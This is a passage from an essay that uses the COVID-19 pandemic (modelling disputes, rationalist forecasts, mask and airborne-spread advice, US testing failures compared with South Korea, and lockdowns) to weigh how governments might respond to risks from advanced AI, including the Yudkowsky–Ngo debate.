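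In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to the claim in the Inquiry's summary that modelling had "established" this, because a model depends on assumptions that may be wrong. The regulator also learned from Ferguson that the model had both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier, so the 23,000 is an estimate of the lives that ministers would have saved by taking both steps a week sooner. Connah replied for the Inquiry, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definitive, but that Hallett had based her finding about timing on all the evidence.

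Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) have broader doubts about the models. They point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, while policymakers had expected a peak around 15 to 20 April. Deaths from COVID-19 typically came about three weeks after infection, so new infections may have started to fall around 20 March, after the voluntary measures but before the lockdown. If so, the legal order mattered less than the Inquiry suggests, and the timing of the earlier advice mattered more. Either way, a week's delay during exponential growth did serious harm, and the argument about AI does not depend on the exact number of deaths.

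### The rationalists' record

The best-known rationalist warning is Jacob Falkovich's *Seeing the Smoke*, published on his blog Putanumonit on 27 February 2020. He applied the smoke experiment from Yudkowsky's essay on AGI to the virus. Falkovich thought that most people already had the information they needed and were waiting for social permission to act on it. He gave his readers that permission and told them to stock up on a month's supply of food, soap and medicine, which would cost about $100. By his figures, cases outside China were doubling every five days. At that rate they would multiply 64-fold in a month, so he criticized journalists who compared the deaths so far with the yearly toll of flu.

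Falkovich had already risked some of his own money on this view. On 17 February, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter what share prices ought to do when a pandemic was plainly on its way. Most people thought prices ought to be falling, but they trusted the market more than themselves. Falkovich, who had not actively traded a share in ten years, sold 10% of his stocks. The American market peaked within days and lost about a third of its value by late March. His sale was a success, and it is awkward for Yudkowsky's view that nobody can predict share prices from public information, though it was only one trade.

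Falkovich seems to have been right that people were afraid of looking foolish. Aaronson (2020), in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, apologised to a friend who had emailed him on 4 February and whose parents later caught the virus. He admitted that fear of ridicule had kept him from warning his friends properly. Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* credits Falkovich's post with making Martin fully aware of the danger. The post also led a reader in Australia to stock up and take a child out of school before the schools closed.

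Others had already given public warnings by the time of Falkovich's post on 27 February. Messonnier had given hers two days before, *The New York Times* had reported on 2 February that the virus looked increasingly like a pandemic, and Imperial College had published its estimate of the reproduction number a month before the post. Barak, on Windows on Theory, compared tweets from Imperial's epidemiologists with those of Robin Hanson, an economist close to the rationalists, between 1 January and 14 February. The epidemiologists began tweeting about the virus first. Hanson correctly said in early February that it would spread widely, but Barak found no information in his tweets that readers could not have got from the experts. This is a weak test because it compares only one institute with one contrarian, but the dates of the other warnings also suggest that the rationalists were not ahead of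 mainstream sources.

The forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website popular with rationalists, were mostly too low. When Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020) closed on 10 February, users gave a 79% chance to more than 100,000 infections by the end of the year. The London modellers' figure of 500,000 for Wuhan alone appeared in the press that day. On 27 February, Martin reports, the Metaculus forecast was a 19% chance of the virus spreading to billions of people. A month later, when much of the world was under lockdown, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020) closed with a median forecast of 331 million. The eventual estimate was above a billion. On Metaculus' *If the total estimated number of novel coronavirus cases before 2021 exceeds* (2020), the median forecast was 2.9 million deaths and the answer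 was 5.7 million.

These errors are reasonable for a new disease, and the forecasters had allowed for worse outcomes. Experts made errors of similar size. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* describes a survey in which experts' median forecast for British deaths in 2020 was 30,000. The official toll was 75,346. Some prominent rationalists, by contrast, expected far too many deaths.

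The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, concluded in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) that predicting the pandemic had been very hard. He cited the "superforecasters", whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified as unusually accurate. On 20 February they gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Alexander gave himself a B-minus. He had begun to prepare half-heartedly in mid-February and in early March advised his readers to prepare.

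He thought that the journalists and officials who dismissed the virus had failed at making decisions. Someone who gave a devastating pandemic a 10% chance was entitled to say that it probably would not happen, but should still have prepared for it. Preparing is worthwhile whenever

*p* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *B* is what the preparations would be worth if it came and *C* is their cost. At 10%, Falkovich's $100 of supplies are a good buy if they would be worth more than $1,000 in a pandemic, and if no pandemic comes you can still eat the food.

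Alexander's examples of good judgment were people who reasoned this way. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic, but that it was too soon to tell people not to worry. Her advice was right even though her forecast was wrong. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci urged people to prepare in February 2020. She had raised a similar alarm about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander does not count that against her, because the danger had been worth preparing for. This is fair when the precautions are minor, but a country that closed its schools for every 10% risk of a pandemic would close them unnecessarily about nine times out of ten.

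So the rationalists' advantage was mainly that they acted on what experts had already published. In Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, Tetlock said that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger". He thought they were worse at adjusting their forecasts as the crisis developed.

### Masks and airborne spread

Some of the outsiders did better on masks than the agencies. On 29 February the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that they would not protect ordinary people and that health workers needed them. Critics found it odd that masks would protect health workers but not the public. The difference is partly explained by the fact that nurses train to fit their masks and spend hours close to infected patients.

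The CDC had advised the public against masks in earlier outbreaks too. When Alexander learned this, he dropped his suspicion that officials were lying to protect hospital supplies, a conclusion many people had reached. He attributed the advice instead to doctors' habit of treating a measure as ineffective until randomised trials have shown that it works. Doctors have good reasons for this habit. Hormone replacement therapy, for example, seemed to protect women against heart disease in observational studies, but trials then found that it increased the risk. For masks, however, researchers could not ethically expose people without them to a virus, so they had only mediocre trials of slightly different questions, and doctors treated "not proven" as "does not work". Alexander thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that masks helped, which was enough to justify wearing something as cheap as a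 piece of cloth. Concern about supplies did play some part in the advice. Fauci said in June 2020 that health officials had been worried about a shortage for medical staff.

Other experts already disagreed with the Western advice. George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, said in March that the big mistake in Europe and the United States was that people were not wearing masks. The US CDC reversed its position on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings, citing new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The WHO changed its advice on 5 June, and England made face coverings compulsory on public transport ten days later.

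Later trials gave only modest support for masks. In the largest, researchers promoted masks in about 300 villages in Bangladesh and compared them with a similar number of other villages. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9%. Most of the villagers still went without masks, so the benefit could be larger in a population that wore them consistently. The agencies were clearly wrong to be so sure that masks did not work, but nobody knows how many deaths this caused.

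The mistake about airborne spread was more basic. The WHO said that people caught the virus mainly from contaminated surfaces and from droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or so of the person who coughs them out. On 28 March it posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." If this had been true, keeping a short distance and washing hands would have been enough. But the virus also travelled in aerosols, particles small enough to float, so people could catch it from across a room and needed ventilation and close-fitting masks.

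By medical convention, any particle more than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across counted as a droplet that fell quickly. This contradicts ordinary physics. Small drops of water fall through still air at a speed that increases with the square of their diameter. A drop 5 micrometres across falls at about three-quarters of a millimetre per second and needs more than half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. A drop would have to be around 100 micrometres across to reach the floor in a few seconds.

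Outbreaks also provided evidence. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, rehearsed for two and a half hours. One had cold-like symptoms, and 52 of the other 60 became ill with confirmed or probable COVID-19. Two people died. Droplets that fall within a metre seem unlikely to have infected so many people in one evening.

In July 2020 the aerosol physicist Lidia Morawska and the virus researcher Donald Milton published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. They asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation, and argued that authorities should do this as a precaution even before the evidence was complete. Three days later the WHO acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It did not plainly call the virus airborne until late 2021. In 2024 the WHO and several national agencies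 agreed to stop distinguishing droplets from aerosols and to speak instead of "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes, which travel "through the air".

British hospitals worked under the same mistaken theory. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) says the first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact and did not consider how much it also spread by aerosol. CATA, an alliance that campaigned for protection against airborne infection, reports that expert witnesses told the Inquiry the virus was airborne. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, recommended a wider membership for the body that writes the guidance and, as quoted by the patient-safety site pslhub, "a cautious approach to transmission risk".

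Widening the membership of the official committees addresses what Yudkowsky calls untrusted knowledge. Specialists in infection control dominated the committees, while the people who understood floating particles were mostly physicists and engineers. A health minister could not easily have distinguished the physicists, who were right, from other outsiders with a theory.

### Agreed experts and divided experts

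Ministers who did little after the WHO declared an emergency in January 2020 failed to heed experts who broadly agreed, while those who told people in March not to wear masks were following their experts' advice. These faults need different remedies, because more deference to official advisers would have helped in February but would have delayed the change of policy on masks and ventilation.

AI is more like the mask dispute, because experts disagree about it. Some leading AI researchers think that AGI could cause human extinction, and others of equal standing regard this as fantasy. A government could therefore do almost anything and still be following expert advice. If governments do not restrain AGI, they may be choosing badly among experts, or choosing the experts who turn out to be wrong. The lost month of February 2020 is weak evidence of how often they would do that. The disputes over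 masks and airborne spread are better evidence. Agencies corrected their advice on masks within months, but took well over a year to fully accept airborne spread.

Alexander's rule helps an official who cannot tell which experts are right, as long as the precaution imposes only a small burden. Suppose half the experts put the chance of disaster at 1% and the other half at 20%. An official who trusts both groups equally would use a figure of about 10%, which is more than enough to justify recommending cloth masks or making AI companies report dangerous incidents. Halting AGI development would be a vastly greater burden. Whether it was worth doing could depend on whether the true figure was nearer 1% or 20%, and averaging the experts' opinions does not settle that.

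Evidence also kept accumulating while the experts argued. Each outbreak like the one in the choir made the droplet theory harder to defend, and agencies that had been wrong in March could still save lives by changing their advice in July. Warning shots may provide similar evidence about AI in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one governments might have to choose between the two groups of experts before the evidence arrived.

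## The failure of COVID-19 testing in the United States

For most of February 2020, the United States had one authorized test for the new virus, and most of the laboratories that received it could not get it to work. Many hospital and university laboratories could make their own tests, but a federal rule stopped them from using these on patients without permission. Yudkowsky later used this episode to predict how governments would handle AGI. Supplying tests was much easier than restraining AGI would be, since experts agreed that the country needed tests and companies wanted to sell them.

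### The CDC's faulty kits

The CDC usually makes the first American test for a new disease. In January 2020 it gave the job to a small laboratory that studied coronaviruses, with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. The main official account of what went wrong there is *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department.

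The research laboratory had no written procedures for manufacturing a test. On 15 January its lead scientist told managers the work needed about 20 more people. About 13 came, some part-time, and colleagues remembered the lead scientist phoning other parts of the agency to plead for help.

Scientists need the virus's genetic material to check that a test works, but the CDC had no patient samples yet. Outside manufacturers could not start making a synthetic version for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made it while also making the reagents, the active ingredients of the test. The laboratory would normally have kept these jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in the reagents makes a clean sample look infected. Staff were also using about four versions of the quality-control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before staff had finished the checks.

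The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorized the kit on 4 February, one day after it received the complete application. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported that one component was failing, and two days later 26 had. The component was meant to detect any SARS-like virus in case the new one mutated, and the kit could identify COVID-19 without it. On 26 February, the FDA let laboratories leave it out, after the CDC sent data showing that this did not affect the results. Some laboratories also had trouble with a second component, which they could not leave out.

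An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the test's design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled the kits. CDC investigators later agreed about the contamination but thought a design flaw might have contributed. An early government inquiry criticised the small laboratory. BuzzFeed News questioned that criticism, reporting that Congress, CDC leaders and several administrations had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades.

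The lack of a fallback did more harm than the CDC's bad batch of test kits. Any manufacturer can produce a bad batch, and the CDC had a working kit within two months of China publishing the genome. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), FDA officials assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing patients, and learned from the press that far fewer were. When they asked on 21 February, the CDC told them that only seven were using the kit, but assured them that those seven and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

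### The emergency rule and the Seattle Flu Study

In normal times, an American laboratory can develop a test and use it on patients without asking the FDA, which maintains that it has the power to review such tests but has mostly chosen not to. *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021), a briefing for Congress, explains how the emergency reversed this. On 4 February, the health secretary declared that circumstances justified emergency authorizations, which require less evidence than full approval. This gave companies that sell test kits a faster route to market, but it also meant that hospital laboratories needed an authorization they would not have needed without the emergency.

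The FDA's reason was that a wrong result for an infectious disease harms people other than the patient. Someone whose test misses the infection may infect their family. Suppose laboratories test 5 million people, of whom 1%, or 50,000, have the virus. A test that catches 98% of infections and correctly clears 99% of healthy people will miss 1,000 cases and wrongly tell 49,500 people that they are infected. A badly made test will do much worse. This is a good reason to check tests, but a country with no tests will miss all 50,000 cases.

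Regulations also hindered the Seattle Flu Study. Its researchers, including the infectious-disease specialist Helen Chu, had been collecting nasal swabs from people around Seattle with flu symptoms. They had a working coronavirus test and asked to use it on the swabs. Officials refused because the laboratory was not certified to test patients and the participants had agreed only to flu research. The team began testing anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled, which meant it was spreading locally. A few days later, state regulators told them to stop.

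On 24 February the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let its members use their own tests. On 29 February the FDA began allowing laboratories certified for complex testing to test patients once they had checked their own test and notified the agency. They then had 15 working days to apply for authorization. The new policy did not help the Seattle researchers, who still had no certificate. *Lessons From COVID-19*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists the lack of any way to use such non-clinical laboratories among the main flaws in the American system (Sluzala and Haislmaier 2022).

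Seven laboratories had signed up by the end of the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. The slow start suggests that the rule was only one obstacle. Of the 226 test developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General they had tried to get material for checking their tests, 173 said it was difficult, and most developers could not get patient samples until mid to late March. Swabs also ran short, and the military flew some in from northern Italy. Lifting the rule in early February would have helped the laboratories that already had a working test, but it would not have produced hundreds of such laboratories by the end of the month.

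The FDA's worries about quality also proved justified. One of the first seven laboratories withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with how they had designed or checked theirs. When the FDA later examined 125 applications from laboratories, it found such problems in 82.

The FDA loosened its rules much further for antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus in the past. On 16 March it allowed companies to sell these without authorization, provided they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April more than 150 were on the market, many of them inaccurate and some falsely advertised as diagnosing current infections. The FDA began to require applications again in May, and its officials have since called the March policy "flawed".

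### South Korea in the same weeks

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case on 20 January, so it is easy to compare them.

| 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 January | The CDC is developing its own kit | Officials invite companies to submit tests and publish a method for them to copy |
| 4 February | The FDA authorizes the CDC's kit | Regulators authorize the first commercial test |
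| 7 February | Public laboratories are receiving the CDC's kits | 47 medical institutions start testing, which raises national capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day |
| 20–21 February | Seven public laboratories are using the kit | Officials start testing about 9,000 members of a church at the centre of an outbreak |
| 29 February | The FDA relaxes its rule after a few hundred people have had a test | More than 80,000 people have had a test |

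By the end of February, the United States had tested about 1.5 people per million, if "a few hundred" means 500, and South Korea had tested about 1,500 per million. US testing then expanded quickly. Manufacturers released over a million tests in the first week of March and over ten million in the third. By late March the United States had tested more people than South Korea, though its population is more than six times as large.

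South Korea developed tests quickly without lowering its standards. According to the Brookings Institution (2021), health officials met private laboratories early, urged them to develop tests and offered rapid approval, and the country had four effective tests by the end of February. FDAnews reported that the FDA later studied the Korean system and found that Korean regulators had inspected manufacturers' quality systems and tried out the products themselves. The FDA had done neither for its emergency authorizations, relying on the companies' own data. So the tradeoff the FDA felt it faced between fast tests and good tests resulted partly from its late start.

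South Korea expanded testing quickly because it had learned from an earlier failure. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government had been slow to bring in private laboratories and had no authorized tests to give them. Afterwards it set up a standing group of officials and private experts and created its own emergency authorization for tests. It first used the new system for Zika in 2016, when the expansion to private laboratories took about 60 days. In 2020 the expansion took 10 days, and officials decided on it when the country had only four confirmed cases.

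South Korea's response is a good example of a warning shot that worked. The government learned from a small disaster and acted on the lesson five years later, before the next one had done much damage at home. Conditions were favourable because the second danger closely resembled the first and the remedy made money for Korean companies. American officials had also dealt with outbreaks, and the FDA had been able to issue emergency authorizations since 2004. But the CDC had always led on testing, and American officials expected it to do so again.

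### The agencies' reasons and the causes of inadequacy

Fear of blame does not fully explain the FDA's decisions about COVID-19 tests, because the agency changed its rule and from 29 February knowingly accepted worse tests in order to get more of them. Yudkowsky's account of incentives could explain its earlier caution, since regulators can expect more blame for a bad test than for a late one.

Incentives explain more about the CDC's conduct in the years before the pandemic than in early 2020. The agency issued a quality manual for its infectious-disease laboratories in 2013 but never required them to follow it, and it told the HHS Office of Inspector General that the main obstacle to an agency-wide quality system was cost. Nobody gets much credit for paying to prevent an error. In January and February 2020, the people making the test kit very much wanted to succeed. They described working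 around the clock under daily pressure from their superiors, and the haste probably contributed to the contamination.

The second cause in Yudkowsky's book, knowledge that officials cannot trust, played a smaller part. The FDA was hearing from only one side, so it did not have to choose between rival experts. It dealt with the CDC as the developer of the kit and had no regular contact with the laboratories trying to use it. Many of those laboratories did not know that they could apply to use their own tests. The FDA changed its policy within five days after their association wrote to it.

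The Seattle case comes closest to the third cause, a bad equilibrium. The FDA could authorize a test but could not certify a laboratory, which was another agency's job, and neither agency could consent on the participants' behalf. But the FDA could change the main rule alone, and did so with a single guidance document that it could have published on 10 February, when it first heard about the faulty kits. This looks more like Aaronson's bureaucracies, where a few identifiable people could have solved the problem sooner. A minor trap appeared later, when the FDA let commercial manufacturers sell diagnostic tests before authorization. Few did, and one manufacturer explained that insurers would not pay for unauthorized tests.

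Much of the remaining failure was ordinary lack of preparation. The country depended on one supplier and had no plan in case that supplier failed. South Korea had been just as unprepared in 2015 and fixed the problem without changing its form of government or how it pays its officials, which weakens the premise that such failures come from lasting features of institutions. U.S. policy has been less consistent. In August 2020 HHS barred the FDA from requiring review of laboratories' own tests, then reversed that decision in November 2021 under a new president. Adashi and Cohen (2022), in *SARS-CoV-2 Laboratory-Developed Tests*, quote the new health secretary's explanation that the ban had limited the FDA's power to deal with "certain problematic COVID-19 tests".

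### Yudkowsky and Ngo on what the failure teaches

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the testing failure in September 2021, in a written debate about AGI that Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. Ngo, the more hopeful of the two, asked Yudkowsky how he expected governments to respond to AI. Yudkowsky said he could not know this in any detail, but he was sceptical when people imagined helpful responses that seemed to come from a "nicer political universe", one that had handled COVID-19 quite differently.

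Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's view ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters. Yudkowsky agreed, because nothing like it had ever happened. The best precedent he could think of was the Cold War, when the American and Soviet governments installed a hotline between their leaders and avoided steps that might have led to a full nuclear exchange. He took this as the upper limit of what governments can achieve together, and doubted that today's governments could do even that.

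His own leading guess was that governments would not react at all. He expected them to prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before anyone defaulted. He put the chance of this at over 50% for any single government, such as the American or British one.

He then considered what would happen if governments did react. He asked what way of thinking could have predicted that the FDA would respond to a major pandemic by banning hospitals from doing their own tests. The best rule he had found was that the government will react with "a flabbergasting level of incompetence" and do exactly the wrong thing, in a specific way that nobody can foresee.

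Ngo replied that one could also conclude that governments will be very willing to restrict new technologies, even at enormous expense, when there is a small risk of great harm. If that is true, it is good news for anyone who wants governments to restrain AGI.

Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic". He thought Ngo had taken a massive failure and searched for an abstract description that made it sound as though governments would do the right thing next time. Soares warned Yudkowsky to be careful about attacking the person, and said Ngo might not be reasoning that way. Ngo said he had offered the rule to show that Yudkowsky's view "cherrypicks pessimistic interpretations" of events that can be read in other ways, and not as his main prediction.

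Yudkowsky then argued that Ngo's description did not fit the facts. The hospitals were using well-established methods, so there was little new technology to fear. The FDA was guarding against bad results from the hospitals' tests when the CDC's tests were the ones giving bad results, and the shortage of tests was about to cause far greater harm. He added that if governments behaved as Ngo suggested, they would have agreed on an effective worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which they had not.

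Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns more severe than any before, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen them. But he thought the more basic lesson was that governments respond far worse in practice than people imagine when they picture a problem being handled well.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed the speed of AI progress, which matters because Ngo thought governments might behave differently after a decade of rapid change and several warning shots. Yudkowsky did not expect such a decade. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars reached the market, though two months later he withdrew the word "expect" and called the claim a very tentative guess. Companies have since started selling rides in driverless taxis, so events have favoured Ngo on that point.

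A reader later complained that Ngo had never properly answered the objection about gain-of-function research. Ngo replied that strong forces oppose technological progress and have held back nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering. He did not conclude from this that governments would ban every such technology, or even the most harmful ones, since the opposition is not rational enough to be well targeted. But he thought COVID-19 was an example of both general government failure and wariness towards new technology. He said that anyone who thought this wariness would not matter for AI should argue for that view.

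### Which rule fits the testing case

Ngo's rule explains the ban on hospital tests better than Yudkowsky allowed. The tests used old methods, but the law treats a test for a new virus as a new medical product, and the FDA justified the ban by saying that a wrong result could do harm. Someone who knew only Ngo's rule in January 2020 might have guessed that regulators would delay new tests. Yudkowsky's rule would not have helped them guess this, because he says nobody can predict the particular mistake.

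The antibody tests count against Ngo's view. Two weeks after relaxing its rule on diagnostic tests, the FDA let companies sell antibody tests with almost no restriction, and the results were poor. The FDA was first too strict and then too lax, which makes it look a lot like the agency Yudkowsky described. His rule best describes the federal government in early 2020. It does not easily explain the FDA's quick corrections, and it fails in South Korea, where the government did roughly the right thing in the first weeks.

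These events are only weak evidence for choosing between the two rules, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose Yudkowsky's rule implies that a blundering regulator is too strict half the time and too lax half the time, while Ngo's implies that it is too strict 80% of the time. The ban on hospital tests then multiplies the odds in favour of Ngo's rule by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6, and the antibody policy multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. Together they multiply the odds by 0.64, so someone who began undecided would end up at 39% for Ngo's rule. The ban alone would have moved the same person to 62%. If that person counted the ban only as a government failure, the odds would not change, because both rules imply a failure.

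A narrower rule fits the American facts better than either of these. Agencies keep using their existing powers in the usual way until somebody makes them stop. The FDA normally blocks a new medical product until its maker has shown that it works, and in February 2020 it did the same with hospitals' tests. In 2021 no government required a company to get permission before training a powerful AI model, so training one was allowed by default.

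The three rules lead to different forecasts. Yudkowsky's rule implies that governments will probably ignore AGI, and will do something useless or harmful if they notice it. Ngo's implies that AI developers will meet serious political opposition, and that governments may accept large economic losses to restrict them. The narrower rule implies that regulators will delay AI products in fields such as medicine, where companies already need approval, but will not restrict the training of more powerful models until legislators pass new laws.

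Yudkowsky expected something similar. Later in the same conversation, he said that regulation was the main obstacle to new vaccines and cheap housing, and that it would also keep AI from having much effect on the economy before AGI arrived. So he agreed with Ngo that governments obstruct new technology, but they disagreed about whether the obstruction would ever reach the dangerous work.

The testing case cannot settle that question, because in February 2020 the right decision was to permit more testing. Cases where the right decision is to forbid something would be more informative, particularly if no agency is already responsible for forbidding it. Ngo's rule predicts that governments will often impose restrictions in such cases, while the other two predict that they usually won't. Urgently needed new products, such as vaccines, would also test Ngo's rule, because it implies that regulators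 will hold them back even when the delay causes many deaths.

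## Lockdowns, voluntary distancing and the differences between countries

In March and April 2020, governments that had wasted February ordered much of the world's population to stay at home. This surprised many who believed in civilizational inadequacy. They had correctly predicted that governments would prepare badly, but many had also predicted that the virus would then spread unchecked, which didn't happen in most countries.

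### Forecasts from the first weeks

Sammy Martin collected the failed forecasts in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*. The gloomiest came from Wei Dai on 1 March. In the LessWrong thread *What will be the big picture implications of the coronavirus*, he predicted that 190 to 760 million people would die, or 2.5% to 10% of humanity. He expected the virus to infect about half the world, 10% to 20% of those infected to need a hospital, and most of those to die because hospitals would be full. When another user doubted this, Dai (2020) admitted in *Comment on 'What will be the big-picture implications of the coronavirus'* to having written in a hurry, but still thought a global death rate above 2.5% more likely than not. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021.

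Dai's mistake came partly from early data that greatly overstated hospital cases. Martin later estimated from British records that about 131,000 of some 5.75 million infected people, or 2.3%, had gone into hospital. If half the world had caught the virus and everyone in that 2.3% had died, about 87 million people would have died. That is less than a quarter of the 380 million near the middle of Dai's range, but almost six times the WHO's figure. Bad medical data therefore explain perhaps half of the error, and the rest comes from how people responded to the virus, including the vaccines of 2021. Martin acknowledges the problem with the data but points out that it can't explain why so many people misjudged which measures governments would take.

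Robin Hanson, whose February warning is recounted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Heterodoxy in an Emergency*, made that second kind of mistake. On 19 March he wrote that a government copying only "a few surface features" of China's policy should not have high hopes. Martin takes this to mean that most countries would fail unless they went as far as Wuhan, where officials sealed people into their flats and isolated the sick by force. Within two months, Germany and New Zealand had suppressed the virus with much milder rules. Hanson then limited his pessimism to the United States, where it proved more accurate.

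Some official experts were just as wrong. According to Martin, behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, which was one reason the government delayed imposing one. Some members of the advisory group have since denied that it gave such advice. Compliance was higher than expected. By the time Martin wrote, British hospital admissions had fallen to 13% of their peak, and London had never run out of intensive-care beds, although government modellers had predicted that it would.

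Yudkowsky made the same mistake. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he said of the lockdowns he had failed to foresee, "I didn't even realize that was an option!" He had thought COVID would "rip through everything", and said it still might in places without vaccines. But Wuhan's lockdown had been in the news for weeks before any Western country followed. He seems to have been following a rule that governments react with extreme incompetence, and so didn't consider that they might do something drastic that worked.

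A few people did foresee the drastic measures. On 9 March an economist told the researcher Stefan Schubert that he did not expect many deaths in most rich countries, "but only due to drastic measures". He underestimated the deaths but was right about the measures, though Italy announced its national lockdown the same day. Dai himself lowered his forecast after reading a blog post arguing that any modern population would accept draconian rules rather than let its hospitals collapse.

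### The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect

Martin's explanation is that governments and individuals react more strongly to immediate danger than the pessimists thought, but can't sustain that reaction once the danger recedes. He called this the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, after the mock Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to" in a Terry Pratchett novel. The effect involves no foresight. Martin agrees with the pessimists that planning was dreadful, but says that a strong late reaction made up for much of that failure.

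The reduction in contacts needed to stop cases growing depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R would be 3 without any change in behaviour, and infections fall in proportion to contacts, people must give up two-thirds of their contacts to bring R down to 1. Small differences in R around 1 quickly produce large differences in cases. Over ten generations of infection, which take around seven weeks for this virus, cases multiply about 58-fold if R is 1.5 (1.5¹⁰) and fall to 3% of their starting level if R is 0.7 (0.7¹⁰).

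According to Martin's figures, European lockdowns reduced R to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's reduced it to 0.4. Places with little government coordination did worse, but they rarely saw explosive growth. In much of the United States, R stayed close to 1 for months. Scott Alexander found this suspicious because R seemed unlikely to settle there by chance. He suggested that a control system might be responsible, meaning a process that corrects itself as a thermostat does. People get scared and stay in when cases rise, then relax and go out when cases fall. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the same explanation, and Martin adopted it.

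A simple formula shows how such a system would behave. Let *D* be the number of deaths a day, *k* the strength of people's reaction to them, and *m* the share of normal transmission that government measures leave in place. Ignoring immunity, we can write

R = 3*m* ÷ (1 + *kD*).

Deaths hold steady when R is 1, which happens at *D* = (3*m* − 1) ÷ *k*. If the government does nothing, *m* is 1 and deaths settle at 2/*k*. If it cuts transmission by a third, they settle at 1/*k*, half as many, and if it cuts transmission by two-thirds, they fall to zero.

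Martin says that planning adds to the public's own reaction, so even a few extra measures can be decisive. In this model, extra measures save lives, but people respond to the falling deaths by relaxing, and R drifts back to 1. To end the epidemic, a government has to do enough that the virus would decline even if people stopped being afraid. The model also leaves out delays. Deaths trail infections by about three weeks, so people relax and take fright too late, and R should swing above and below 1. Five weeks after finishing a first set of updates to his essay, Martin reported such a swing in the American data.

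An epidemic with an R of 1 can still be a disaster. If it levels off at a thousand deaths a day, 365,000 people will die in a year. The control system prevented the single enormous peak people had feared in March 2020, but it left the United States with one of the worst records of any rich country.

### Voluntary change and legal orders

If people were mostly protecting themselves, the lockdown orders may deserve less credit than they usually get. Japan is a useful test because, as *Sustaining self-restraint until the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic in Tokyo* explains, its constitution and laws gave the government no way to impose a lockdown. The government could only declare a state of emergency and ask people to stay at home, and many Japanese doubted that asking would be enough. *Japan’s voluntary lockdown* found that the declaration reduced outings by 8.5% in the prefectures it covered.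 That is about the same as the effect of compulsory lockdowns in an American estimate the study cites, which found that they reduced visits to shops by 7.6%.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring American counties with different rules. They found that visits to businesses fell by about 60% but that legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the drop, as most customers had started staying away before they were ordered to.

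The effects of fear and law are hard to separate completely, even by comparing American states with different policies. California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March, Utah only advised it, and Arkansas did neither. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may treat any lockdown, enforced or not, as a signal of how serious the outbreak is. Some of the apparently voluntary change in Arkansas may therefore have been a response to news of California's order.

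The reaction also faded, as Martin's definition implies it should. *Associations between COVID-19 Pandemic, Lockdown Measures and Human Mobility*, a study of 86 countries, found that people followed the rules fairly strictly until mid-May 2020. Movement then rose until mid-October as governments relaxed the rules and the public tired of them. A new wave peaked between November and mid-January, and movement fell again.

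Estimates of how many lives lockdowns saved differ enormously. Martin cites an Imperial College calculation that European lockdowns had saved three million lives by early May 2020. The calculation compared what happened with a scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour at all, but people would have changed it even without lockdowns. People in Sweden, which never ordered its population to stay at home, changed their behaviour a great deal. By the WHO's estimates, Sweden's rate of excess deaths over 2020 and 2021 was about half of Britain's, though well above Norway's.

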